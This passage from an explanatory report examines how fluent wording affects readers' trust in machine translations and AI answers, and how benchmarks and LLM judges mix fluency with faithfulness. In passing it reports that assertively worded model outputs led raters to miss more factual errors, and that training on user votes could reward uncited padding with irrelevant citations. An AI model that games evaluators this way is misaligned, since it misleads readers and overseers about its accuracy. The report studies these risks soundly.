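Here $z_k$ is the difference between the two answers in feature $k$, put on a common scale. A positive $\beta_k$ means users tended to prefer the answer with more of that feature. The coefficient was 0.33 for length and 0.21 for the number of citations.

A language model then compared each cited page with the claim it was meant to support in about 800 conversations. A one-unit advantage in supporting citations went with 1.34 times the odds of winning (coefficient 0.29), and the same advantage in irrelevant citations went with 1.31 times the odds (coefficient 0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

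These are correlations, so they don't prove that an irrelevant citation wins votes. Answers with many citations may also be more thorough, and some of the "irrelevant" citations were for claims the model had inferred from a related page. But if users had been checking the links, supporting citations should have had a clear advantage over irrelevant ones. Checking every link would have been a lot of work. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) audited 2,848 answers about politics, health and the environment, and found that the average number of sources per answer ranged from 7.3 for Gemini to 14.7 for ChatGPT.

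Retrieving more pages didn't make answers less popular with users either. Miroyan and colleagues compared two versions of Perplexity's sonar-pro. The one that took in more search results won 64% of its contests, and the other won 58%. For GPT-4o, the difference was not significant. Votes reflect everything users like, including fluency, so this doesn't contradict the loss of fluency in PaLM. But a developer who trained a model on such votes could end up rewarding it for adding citations, whether or not they supported the text.

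## What readers notice and trust

Any reader of English can tell that "Can the US their occupation sustained" is bad English, but checking whether a fluent translation from German is accurate requires the original and enough German to understand it. Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, point out that fluency can therefore affect trust immediately, while accuracy affects it only if the reader later learns that the translation was wrong. They mention that in October 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man because Facebook had translated "good morning" as "attack them", a fluent phrase that gave readers no sign of the error.

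Readers who don't open the source may not notice when a summary or cited answer misrepresents it, and votes in Search Arena suggest that users seldom check citations closely.

### Ease of reading and belief

Psychologists use the term "processing fluency" for how easy a person finds it to take in information. It describes the reader's experience, not a quality of the text. Well-written text is usually easier to process, but so is text that is in a clear colour or that the reader has seen before.

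In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) had 229 undergraduates judge whether 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", were true. Some statements appeared in colours that were easy to read against the white screen, such as blue and red, and others in colours that were harder to read, such as yellow and light blue. The students judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as expected by chance, and the easy-to-read ones significantly more often. The colours had no bearing on whether the statements were true, so the ease of reading must have influenced the students' judgments.

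The effect was small. *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition* (Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello, 2015) puts it at 0.13 standard deviations, compared with 0.49 for repeating a statement in a meta-analysis of 70 studies. Other experiments cited in the paper on how easy statements were to see or read found effects from 0.12 to 1.65, so the true size is uncertain.

Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, compared how clear colours and familiar content affect how true people judge a statement to be. Participants first read a set of trivia statements, then rated a second set on a six-point scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true". Some of the second set were paraphrases of statements from the first, so their content was familiar. Clear colours raised the average rating from 4.26 to 4.36, while familiar content raised it from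 4.09 to 4.52. In a second experiment, clear colours raised it by 0.24 and familiar content by 0.82.

These experiments provide only indirect evidence about machine-written text. They did not vary the grammar, and participants judged whether statements were true, not whether a source supported them. If the results carry over, familiar content may be a bigger risk than smooth sentences. The details that models invent are often common ones, like the gas stove in the recipe, and readers may accept them because they expect such details.

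People can also learn to treat ease of reading as a warning. Silva and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the true statements in a training round were always hard to read and the false ones easy. After getting feedback on their answers, participants judged hard-to-read statements true more often. In Silva and colleagues' own experiments, the link between repetition and truth was harder to reverse. To learn this way, people have to find out which statements were false, and someone who reads only the summary or translation rarely does.

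### Clumsy translations and misleading ones

Martindale and Carpuat tested how a bad translation changes trust in the system that produced it. They showed 89 people in the US five machine translations of news passages. After reading each one, participants rated their trust in the translation and in the system, and answered a question about the translation's meaning. They then saw a human translation and could revise their ratings.

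Everyone saw the same first three translations and the same last one, all of them good. The fourth was always of the same passage, but the version depended on the group. The control group of 29 saw another good translation, 32 people saw a disfluent one, and 28 saw a fluent one with the wrong meaning.

In the disfluent group, average trust in the system fell from 3.50 after the third translation to 2.31 after the fourth, then recovered as soon as readers saw the good fifth translation. In the misleading group, trust fell by only 0.21, which was not significantly different from the change in the control group. Readers in the misleading group also didn't rate the misleading translation lower after seeing the human translation. Its average rating went from 3.00 to 3.11, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

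Martindale and Carpuat had expected the opposite. In an earlier study of face recognition, people lost more trust in an automated adviser when they had accepted its wrong answer than when they had rejected it. A reader who believes a mistranslation and then sees the correct version should feel similarly let down.

One explanation is that these readers never noticed the contradiction. The analysis included only people who had understood what the misleading translation said, but nobody checked whether they understood the human translation that corrected it. Being wrong also had no consequences for them. With only 28 people, whose reactions varied this much, the true average change could plausibly have been anything from a fall of about 0.8 to a slight rise. The study is therefore good evidence that the misleading translation damaged trust less than the disfluent one, but it can't show that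 the misleading translation did no damage.

The comparison also rests on a single example of each kind, and the disfluent one had problems of meaning as well as style. Half of the participants who had answered every other question correctly misunderstood it, and annotators had rated its accuracy fairly low. It is reasonable for readers to lose trust in a system whose output they can't understand. The more worrying result is that the misleading translation had so little effect on trust, even though it gave readers a much better reason to distrust the system.

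### Knowing some of the source language

In a larger study, *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave readers a reason to care about the meaning. They asked 452 visitors at a language museum in Washington, D.C., to help a fictional Spanish speaker find something she had lost there. The visitors read four of her messages in Spanish with an English translation, said whether each translation seemed correct, and chose which of two pictures matched the place she described. After each choice, they learned whether it was right.

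The second and third translations contained errors, and the type of error depended on the visitor's group. Some visitors saw disfluent English, such as "Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase" for a message about seeing a string instrument in a display case. Others saw fluent mistranslations, some of which matched the wrong picture. For example, a message about stepping on letters and signs in many languages became "Write letters and signs of many languages." The correct picture showed characters on the floor near a lift, and the wrong one showed handwritten notes on a wall.

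What visitors noticed depended on their Spanish:

| Knowledge of Spanish | Visitors | Noticed disfluent translations | Noticed fluent mistranslations |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 36 | Yes | Yes |
| Some | 353 | Yes | No |
| None | 63 | No | No |

"Yes" means that the group rated such translations significantly lower than correct ones. Most visitors were in the middle group and showed the expected asymmetry. Visitors who knew some or no Spanish also chose the wrong picture more often when the mistranslation pointed to it.

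The last row is surprising, because native English speakers had spotted the disfluent sentences when Xiao and colleagues were preparing the materials. Perhaps visitors with no Spanish assumed that the original was equally odd. There were also only 63 of these visitors, divided among three versions of the task, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Still, readers who recognise bad English may not treat it as a sign of a bad translation.

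Visitors who knew no Spanish often relied on a translation without assuming it was right. They could not assess it and had nothing else to rely on. People affected by an error reconsidered whether they would use the tool again. This suggests that the readers in Martindale and Carpuat's study might have reacted more strongly if the misleading translation had caused them problems.

### With the source on the screen

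In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) told 306 people, nearly all native English speakers, that a system called TransLingo would translate English texts into Chinese and back. Participants saw the original English beside the final English, so they could compare the two without knowing Chinese.

In fact, the researchers had prepared all the outputs in advance, and the "translations" were English paraphrases. ChatGPT-4 wrote one version by rewriting the source to make it easy to read. A researcher created the other by revising that paraphrase to restore content it had simplified or left out. The sources were either simple stories, also written by ChatGPT-4, or passages from a nineteenth-century English translation of Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*. Each participant saw either two stories or two *Meditations* passages, both in ChatGPT-4's version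 or both in the revised one, and rated the quality of each compared with the original, from 1 to 7.

| Source | Easy-to-read version | More faithful version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple stories | 5.27 | 5.85 | 0.58 |
| Marcus Aurelius | 5.21 | 5.23 | 0.02 |

For the simple stories, readers clearly preferred the more faithful version and trusted the system more after seeing it (7.43 out of 10, compared with 6.70). For Marcus Aurelius, neither quality nor trust differed significantly between the versions.

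The versions of Marcus Aurelius differed at least as much as those of the stories. For each version, Mao and colleagues took all the content words in it or its source and measured the proportion that appeared in both. This proportion rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in the more faithful version of the stories, and from 0.14 to 0.45 in that of Marcus Aurelius. Word overlap is a crude measure, since an accurate paraphrase can use different words, but the more faithful versions were also closer to their sources on two other automatic measures.

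Mao and colleagues call this an "evaluability gap", in which readers can see the source but their overall rating doesn't reflect what the output kept or changed. One explanation is that sentences averaging 72 words and full of abstract terms are hard to compare with anything. Another is that readers noticed the missing content but decided that the clearer prose made up for it. A single quality rating can't show whether they did.

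The sources also differed in genre, period and length, with only two texts of each kind, so difficulty may not be what mattered. The researchers tested the easy-to-read versions and the more faithful ones in separate periods between August 2023 and February 2025. People's expectations of AI may have changed in between, which could have raised or lowered the ratings of one version. But a general shift in expectations wouldn't easily explain why the difference appeared only for the stories.

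### Preferred answers and trusted wording

Readers can also choose an unfaithful answer even with a readable source in front of them. *The Dangers of trusting Stochastic Parrots* (Chiesurin, Dimakopoulos and colleagues, 2023) compared systems that answer questions in a conversation, including a smaller model trained for this task and GPT-3, an early large language model. Both worked from the same retrieved passages. For 250 questions, five people each saw the two models' answers, the conversation and a Wikipedia passage containing the correct answer. They could choose either answer, both or neither.

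In a study by Chiesurin and colleagues, people chose GPT-3's answer 70% of the time and a smaller model's 33% of the time, although 48% of the GPT-3 answers they chose were unfaithful to the source passage. The researchers conclude that the form of an answer can lead people to skip checking it against the passage.

The 48% figure needs a baseline. Two annotators had checked 500 answers from each system, and about 60% of GPT-3's were unfaithful. If people had chosen among its answers without regard to the passage, about 60% of their choices should have been unfaithful too. The same comparison for all three systems in the study, including GPT-3 without any passages, shows that people favoured faithful answers every time:

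| System | Faithful among all answers checked (%) | Faithful among answers people chose (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller trained model | 57.8 | 84 to 95 |
| GPT-3 with passages | 39.6 | 52 |
| GPT-3 alone | 22.0 | 33 |

The 250 questions may have had a different mix of faithful and unfaithful answers from the full 500, so this comparison is approximate. But it suggests that people gave faithfulness some weight and other qualities more. GPT-3's answers averaged 24 words, compared with nine for the smaller model, and often included information that the passage didn't contain. Some of that information may have been true, so a reader who preferred the fuller answer wasn't necessarily misled.

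In a separate experiment, Chiesurin and colleagues isolated the effect of wording by writing pairs of answers that differed in only one feature and asking people which they trusted more. This time, all the answers were faithful, and participants knew that. They trusted the answer that repeated more of the question's words 58% of the time, and the one that repeated fewer 32% of the time. They also trusted a complete sentence more often than a fragment, by 66% to 26%. If people asked a system for the capital of Spain, they would apparently trust "The capital of Spain is Madrid" more than "Madrid".

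Wording can therefore change trust even when the information stays the same. But every answer in the experiment was faithful, so it doesn't show that the same wording would make people trust an unfaithful answer. The preference test did include unfaithful answers, but these differed in length and content as well as wording.

### Does fluency deceive readers?

Fluent wording might deceive readers by hiding errors or by persuading them of things they would otherwise doubt. The evidence that it hides errors is much stronger. Museum visitors who knew some Spanish noticed clumsy translations but missed fluent mistranslations, and a misleading news translation barely affected trust.

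The evidence that ease of reading persuades readers is weaker. The colour experiments found an effect on belief, but it was often small, and Chiesurin and colleagues tested the effect of wording on trust only with faithful answers. In Mao and colleagues' study, the easier version never got a significantly higher rating than the more faithful one, even when the source was difficult. If ease of reading had strongly biased the ratings, the easier version should have won at least for difficult sources. Both versions were readable English, though, so the study provides little evidence about how readers compare a polished text with a clumsy one.

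A direct test would be to put the same error in a polished sentence and a clumsy one, then ask readers whether they believe each. Readers would probably distrust the clumsy version more, but clumsiness wouldn't be a useful safeguard, because readers who distrust bad grammar will also reject faithful text, such as the awkward translation that preserved the question about Iraq. It would be better to make errors of meaning easier to see.

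### Highlights and other aids

Martindale and Carpuat suggested flagging suspect translations for the user. Two experiments from 2025 found little benefit from one way of doing this, highlighting the doubtful words.

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, studied people who spoke only one language and had to decide whether a machine translation was good enough to share. An English speaker sending a message in a foreign language, for example, understands the source but can't read the output, so its fluency is no help at all. Participants decided first without assistance and then with one of four aids:

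- highlighted errors
- an explanation of the translation's quality by a language model
- a translation of the output back into the original language
- a table of questions and answers for comparing the source with the output

Every aid except highlighting significantly improved users' decisions. The question-and-answer tables worked best, and users also found them the most helpful and least tiring. Highlighting may have helped so little because it shows where an error might be but not what is wrong. If a table gives one time for a meeting in the source and another in the translation, the user can see the mistake without knowing the second language.

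In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) tested highlights on text in the reader's own language. They gave 148 fellow IBM employees short biographies written by ChatGPT, in which 43% of the individual facts were wrong. Each person saw the biographies in one of five forms, always with a link to the Wikipedia article, and judged whether particular statements about the subject were correct.

| What readers saw | Trust in the system (1 to 5) | Correct judgments (%) |
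|---|---|---|
| Original text | 3.22 | 78 |
| Wrong claims highlighted | 3.23 | 66 |
| Correct claims highlighted | 3.31 | 78 |
| Wrong claims removed | 3.87 | 86 |
| Wrong claims made vague | 3.87 | 90 |

The researchers might make a claim vague by changing "moving to Paris in 1950" to "moving to another country in the 1950s". Readers who saw vague or shortened text judged significantly more statements correctly than those who saw the wrong claims highlighted. Readers who saw highlighting appeared to do worse than those who saw the original text, but the difference was not statistically significant.

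The highlights did poorly even though they came from the same human labels that Do and Geyer used to grade readers' judgments. A reader who rejected the highlighted claims and accepted the rest would have been right nearly every time. Readers may have misunderstood or doubted the highlights. Their design may also matter, since Do and Geyer cite earlier work in which colouring every phrase by its estimated accuracy made answers easier to check.

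The better results for removal and vagueness are less surprising, because those readers no longer saw the false claims. Their greater trust was also justified, since the text was more accurate. An automatic detector would make mistakes that the human labels avoided, deleting some correct claims and leaving some false ones. Removal also works poorly for translations, because deleting a doubtful sentence leaves out part of the source, and a reader who doesn't know the source language can't tell what is missing.

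## What a benchmark that rewards fluency can certify

Readers who can't check a text against its source may rely on a benchmark score instead. Many benchmarks combine fluency and faithfulness in one score, which often ranks systems correctly. That is enough for someone choosing between two systems. But someone certifying a system, for example to summarise patient records, needs to know that it makes serious errors rarely enough for that job, and a combined score is little help in estimating how often a system is unfaithful.

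### Averages and word overlap

Suppose people rate two invented summarisation systems from 1 to 5 on the four SummEval scales:

| | Fluency | Coherence | Relevance | Consistency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 4.40 |
| System B | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 4.375 |

System A wins, although its summaries are much less faithful. Its advantages on the first three scales add up to 1.3 points, slightly more than the 1.2 points it loses on consistency. Consistency counts for 25% of this average, and raising that to 27% would put B ahead.

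The consistency scores are averages too. If every summary got either 1 or 5 for consistency, A's 3.4 would mean that 40% of its summaries got the lowest score, compared with 10% of B's.

Someone who sees only the overall average $a$ can still work out the lowest consistency score $c$ that it allows. None of the other three scores can exceed 5, so

$$c \ge 4a - 15.$$

A's average of 4.40 therefore guarantees only that its consistency score is at least 2.6. Guaranteeing a consistency score of at least 4.5 would require an average of at least 4.875, which means near-perfect scores on every measure.

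The same thing happens in real leaderboards. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) averages four tests of factual accuracy: answering from a supplied document, answering questions about images, recalling facts from training, and searching the web. OpenAI's o3 averaged 52.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 51.3, but on the document test o3 scored 36.2 and Claude scored 62.1. A company that used the average to choose between them for questions about its own documents would have picked o3, which scored lower on that test. None of the four tests measures fluency, but averaging fluency with faithfulness can hide a low faithfulness score in the same way.

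Word overlap with a reference text also mixes fluency with faithfulness. Suppose the reference summary is "Regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019". The false summary "Regulators rejected the first Ebola vaccine in 2019" shares seven of its eight words with the reference. The correct summary "The first Ebola vaccine won approval in 2019" shares only six. The false summary also matches more two-word sequences, five out of seven compared with four for the correct one.

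Overlap metrics reward fluency to some extent, since a jumbled sentence would match fewer word sequences. But one wrong word lowers the score very little, however important the word is. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a review of 134 studies, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) note that common overlap metrics measure similar wording, not medical correctness. In *M-GATE*, a benchmark of language proficiency, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) add that these metrics penalise valid paraphrases.

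### When nearly every output is fluent

Current models write so well in major languages that their fluency scores bunch together near the top of the scale, a ceiling effect. If every system scores 4.9 for fluency, those scores can't affect the ranking, but they still raise every average. A system that scored 4.9 for fluency, coherence and relevance but only 2.0 for consistency would average about 4.2, which looks like a good result.

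A ceiling also makes it hard to learn how much fluency matters to people. If hardly any outputs in a study contain grammatical errors, the ratings can't show how heavily raters would penalise such errors. A finding that fluency had no effect on ratings may mean only that fluency hardly varied.

Near-perfect fluency scores may partly reflect lenient LLM judges. Burkert and colleagues asked more than 50 models whether sentences in 30 languages were grammatical. The best model scored 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the models mostly erred by accepting ungrammatical sentences. Linguists had kept the sentences that current models found hardest, so the models would do better on ordinary text. Still, a near-perfect fluency score from an LLM judge is weak evidence of good grammar in a language like Finnish, where the researchers say models accept mistakes that a child would catch.

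Burkert and colleagues also write that most evaluations of multilingual models reward fluency. They support this with a survey of how existing benchmarks work, but did not measure how much fluency changes the scores.

### Preference scores and assertive wording

Many developers ask people for a single preference score without specifying the criteria. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested which errors such a score reflects. The study used 900 texts, mostly written by models of the time, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowd workers rated each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Another group marked which of ten types of error each text contained, and a regression estimated how much each type lowered the rating.

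Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most. Making false statements or misrepresenting the material in the prompt (the study's version of unfaithfulness) lowered it much less. Fluency errors had no measurable effect, but they occurred in fewer than 1% of the texts, so the null result is a ceiling effect and doesn't show that people ignore grammar.

The low weight on factual errors could mean that raters didn't care about them or didn't notice them. The weight may also be an underestimate, because the crowd workers who marked errors agreed less about false statements (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94). Unreliable marks make any connection with the ratings look weaker than it is.

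As an attention check, the workers also saw some texts that a model had written for a different prompt. These texts were irrelevant but no more likely to be false. The workers still marked more factual errors in them, so a bad overall impression seems to have affected their judgment of accuracy. A good impression may have the opposite effect, though this check didn't test that.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to write either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or cautiously and uncertainly. They then compared the crowd workers' error marks with their own careful annotations of a sample. The workers missed factual errors and misrepresentations in general, and missed more of them in assertive text.

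The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious outputs than in ordinary ones, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowd workers thought the cautious ones had more. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their labels are not a neutral standard, but this is still good evidence that tone affects perceived accuracy.

The study by Hosking and colleagues is weaker evidence about preference scores. Assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, which doesn't show whether people liked texts because they were assertive or thought good texts sounded assertive. Assertiveness is also different from fluency, since a cautious sentence can be fluent. Hosking and colleagues write that annotators look for shortcuts and are more likely to judge by superficial properties like fluency than to check facts. That is plausible, but their experiments don't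 test it because they never varied fluency.

### Do LLM judges reward fluency?

A judge that sees only the output must rely mostly on how it reads and what the judge already knows. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measured how much this matters. In one example, a user asked for the average cost of a second-floor addition. The system found three relevant passages, one of which gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, but replied that they didn't contain enough information to tell. A judge that saw only this careful, fluent answer found no error in three runs, but it found the error when it also saw the passages.

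The researchers then ran three judges on a collection of statements with human labels. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty statements that a judge flags and the share of sound ones that it leaves alone. Guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Every judge with the source did far better than any judge without it, although their prices differed by a factor of 10 or more.

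A reference summary is a poor substitute for the source. On news summaries, a judge that saw only a correct reference did no better than one that saw neither the reference nor the source. Showing the judge the reference as well as the source removed 82% of the precision that the source provided, probably because the judge treated acceptable differences from the reference as errors. Kumar and colleagues work for a company, Hosho, and most of the numerical predictions they recorded beforehand failed, but showing the source helped all three judges a lot.

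These results show that judges miss errors when they lack the information needed to detect them. There is little direct evidence on whether fluent wording sways judges that have that information. Some earlier studies found that LLM judges prefer text with low perplexity, meaning text that is predictable to the judge. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this preference explains why judges often favour answers in English. Judges chose between a right and a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions, sometimes with the two answers in different languages.

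For M-Prometheus-14B, a multilingual judge model, the correlation between its preference and the difference in perplexity between two answers was only about −0.3 to −0.4. That difference therefore accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in its preferences. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one.

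Even this modest correlation may overstate the effect of wording. A model that can answer a question correctly assigns the right option a higher probability and chooses it, even if it has no bias towards fluent text. Zhou and colleagues also gave the judges no source to check, so the study didn't test faithfulness.

The healthcare review by Li and colleagues lists overvaluing "fluent but weak reasoning" among the possible biases of LLM judges, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens. In the studies that compared judges with medical experts, agreement was often moderate to strong, though it varied a lot by task.

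A judge that misses most errors can still agree with human labels most of the time if most of the outputs are sound. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, tested several judging prompts on about 400 responses, most of which people had marked as faithful. With one prompt, which the researchers rejected, GPT-4o agreed with the human labels 84% of the time but judged 98% of the unfaithful responses to be faithful.

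### Checkers on difficult summaries

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested automatic checkers on summaries that were hard to judge. It used passages whose summaries had caused the most disagreement among popular checkers, and annotators marked errors in 660 summaries by ten models. The best checker, GPT-4 Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of 58%, and several others were close to chance.

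The poor results are partly explained by the choice of summaries on which checkers disagreed. At least one checker must be wrong about each such summary, and the test included several of the checkers used in the selection. The results therefore show that checkers do badly on difficult cases, not that they are useless in general. Human annotators also found these cases difficult. Their agreement was sometimes as low as 0 at first, though it rose to 0.75 for the clear cases after they discussed their disagreements.

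Stronger models judge summaries more accurately. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* reports tests on the same collection, excluding summaries with debatable labels. OpenAI's o3-mini-high reached a balanced accuracy of 69% on its own, and 84% when it was also given the other nine summaries of the same passage with errors marked by humans. Even with that help, it passed 74 of the 396 summaries with clear errors and rejected 27 of the 203 sound ones.

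That method works only if people have already marked errors in other summaries of the same article. It is a good way to test new models on an old set of articles, but it can't check a summary of a document that nobody has annotated.

### Separate checks for fluency and faithfulness

FACET is an automatic evaluator for translations that looks for different kinds of error separately. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, run the same small model, GPT-4.1 mini, three times:

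- For fluency, it sees only the translation.
- For accuracy, it sees the source and the translation.
- For consistent naming, it sees the whole translated document and looks for people, places or terms whose names change.

Hiding the source stops errors of meaning from affecting the fluency check. But good wording could still affect the accuracy check, because a model has to read the translation to judge its accuracy.

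One Czech article was about a workshop that made metal files. The German translation called it a brush factory in the headline and a grinding shop in the text. FACET's third check flagged the change of name, but the accuracy check did not flag that both names were wrong. The accuracy check did flag that the translation had turned the village's tradition of file-making into a tradition of pilgrims.

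Nobody knows yet how accurate FACET is, because WMT had not released the human scores when Kim and colleagues wrote their paper. They report only how it ranks the systems. Machine translations that people had corrected came first or second in all six language pairs where they appeared, while translations that people wrote from scratch had an average rank of 13. FACET may favour polished translations, or ones that stay close to the structure of the source.

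FACET also combines the qualities into one total at the end. It gives each error a severity from 1 to 4 and adds up the severities. An invented statement always counts as 4, the same as four minor wording errors. Anyone who wanted to know whether a translation was accurate would have to use the separate lists of errors.

FACTS Grounding leaves fluency out of the score. It contains 1,719 requests, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens, and the model must answer only from that document. A response fails if it contains even one unsupported claim. Because a model could pass by writing almost nothing, LLM judges also check whether the response answers the request. "Wind energy is good because it's renewable and clean, but it has some challenges too" would fail as a summary of a detailed report, even if the report supports it.

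In the first version of the benchmark, final scores ranged from 61.7% for OpenAI's o1-preview to 83.6% for an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. Failing the responses that didn't answer the request lowered scores by 1 to 5 percentage points and switched the order of the top two models.

The benchmark's weak point is its judges. Jacovi and colleagues used three judges, which Cheng and colleagues replaced with two newer ones for the second version. Both teams compared their judges with human labels. The table also includes o3-mini-high with human-marked examples. The figures come from three different sets of texts, so they don't show which judge is best.

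| Judge | Tested by | Unfaithful texts passed (%) | Faithful texts rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Jacovi and colleagues | 32 | 17 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Jacovi and colleagues | 45 | 11 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Jacovi and colleagues | 56 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | Cheng and colleagues | 32 | 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cheng and colleagues | 51 | 17 |
| o3-mini-high with examples | *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness* | 19 | 13 |

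The second version averages the scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. If these judges made errors at these rates on every model, a perfectly faithful model would score about 78%, and a model that was never faithful would score about 42%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2% would then be close to perfect. But o3 scored 36.2%, which is below 42%, so either the error rates differ between models or o3 lost many points for not answering the request. The judges' error rates also come from only 68 unfaithful responses. The scores are useful for comparing models, but 74.2% can't be read as the share of responses that were faithful.

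Judges may also favour their own developers' models. Jacovi and colleagues found that models rated their own outputs about 3% higher on average, so they used judges from three companies.

### The case for a single score

A single score is cheap to collect and easy to use. Expert annotation is slow and expensive, and a buyer comparing 15 models may not want to study four columns of figures for each. Cheng and colleagues say they publish an average because it makes comparison easier, but they recommend the separate results for a fuller picture.

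A score that rewards fluency also usually ranks systems correctly when they differ widely in quality, because a much stronger system tends to be both more fluent and more faithful. In the WMT data, accuracy and fluency rose together except among the best systems. A developer who wants to know whether a large new model is better than a small old one probably doesn't need separate scores for fluency and faithfulness.

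This argument is weakest for comparing the leading systems, which are the ones buyers mostly choose among. Their fluency scores are all close to the maximum, and the more fluent system may be the less accurate one. The correlation can also weaken once developers optimise for the score, as Unbabel reportedly did with Comet.

Even if a benchmark ranks systems correctly, the top system could be unfaithful in 1% of its outputs or in 30%. A benchmark that mostly rewards fluency can certify that a system writes well, if its judges are reliable in the language being tested. A preference benchmark can certify that people like the results, but neither kind can certify that the outputs are faithful.

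Scoring fluency and faithfulness separately need not take much more work. If an evaluation already compares outputs with their sources, its designers can publish a faithfulness score without further work. Kumar and colleagues also found that a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source kept 98% of the recall it had with the full text, so checking outputs against long documents could take less computation than it seems.

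### What certification requires

To certify faithfulness, a benchmark needs a separate pass mark for it that high fluency can't offset. If the minimum consistency score were 4.5, system B would pass and system A would fail. Limiting the share of outputs with errors would be better still, because an average lets many perfect summaries make up for one that contains an invented death. The benchmark must also check that the system answered the request, since a system can easily avoid unsupported claims by copying the source or saying almost nothing.

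The certifier then has to decide which errors count. Bao and colleagues separate "unwanted" errors from "benign" ones, which are unsupported but true or reasonable, and from "questionable" ones, which people disagree about. GPT-4o had unwanted errors in 39% of its summaries and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 49%. With all three types included, the figures were 66% and 84%, and Claude fell from fourth place to joint seventh out of ten. (These rates apply only to FaithBench's difficult cases.)

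Neither way of counting is right for every use. A reader of a news summary may welcome a correct date that the article left out, but a doctor would be less happy with a summary of a patient's record that added a likely diagnosis, even if it proved correct. A certificate for medical use might therefore allow a few harmless additions but set a much stricter limit on errors that could change treatment.

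The test documents should resemble those the system will work with. In FaithBench, the middle half of the passages had between 106 and 380 words, so its results provide little evidence about summaries of long contracts. FACTS Grounding has much longer documents, though they average only 2,500 tokens, and it avoids requests that need expert knowledge or mathematics. Difficulty matters too. Error rates jumped when Vectara moved to harder documents.

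The test also needs enough outputs. If a system makes an error in a share $p$ of its outputs, the chance of finding none in $n$ random outputs is $(1-p)^n$. To get an upper limit with 95% confidence, we find the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For $n = 300$, this gives 0.0099. So if a certifier checks 300 random outputs and finds no errors, the true error rate is very likely below about 1%. One error raises the limit to about 1.6%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 outputs without an error.

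The outputs must also be independent. FaithBench has 660 summaries of only 66 passages, and a confusing passage could cause the same mistake in all ten of its summaries. A certifier would learn more from one summary each of 300 documents than from ten summaries each of 30 documents.

This calculation assumes that the certifier detects every error. If it detects only a share $d$ of the unfaithful outputs, the limit becomes roughly $0.0099/d$. With examples, o3-mini-high caught 81% of the summaries with clear errors. At that rate, 300 outputs without a flag would imply a limit of about 1.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 49%, which would imply a limit of about 2%.

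In practice, neither checker would pass all 300 outputs. At a false alarm rate of 13%, a checker would flag about 40 even if every output were faithful. People would have to check the flagged outputs against their sources, and also check a random sample of the rest to estimate how many errors the checker had missed.

A benchmark result applies only to the version tested. A developer who changes the model, prompt or search step would need to repeat the test, because an update can make answers correct more often but supported by their sources less often, as Oumi found with Google's AI Overviews.
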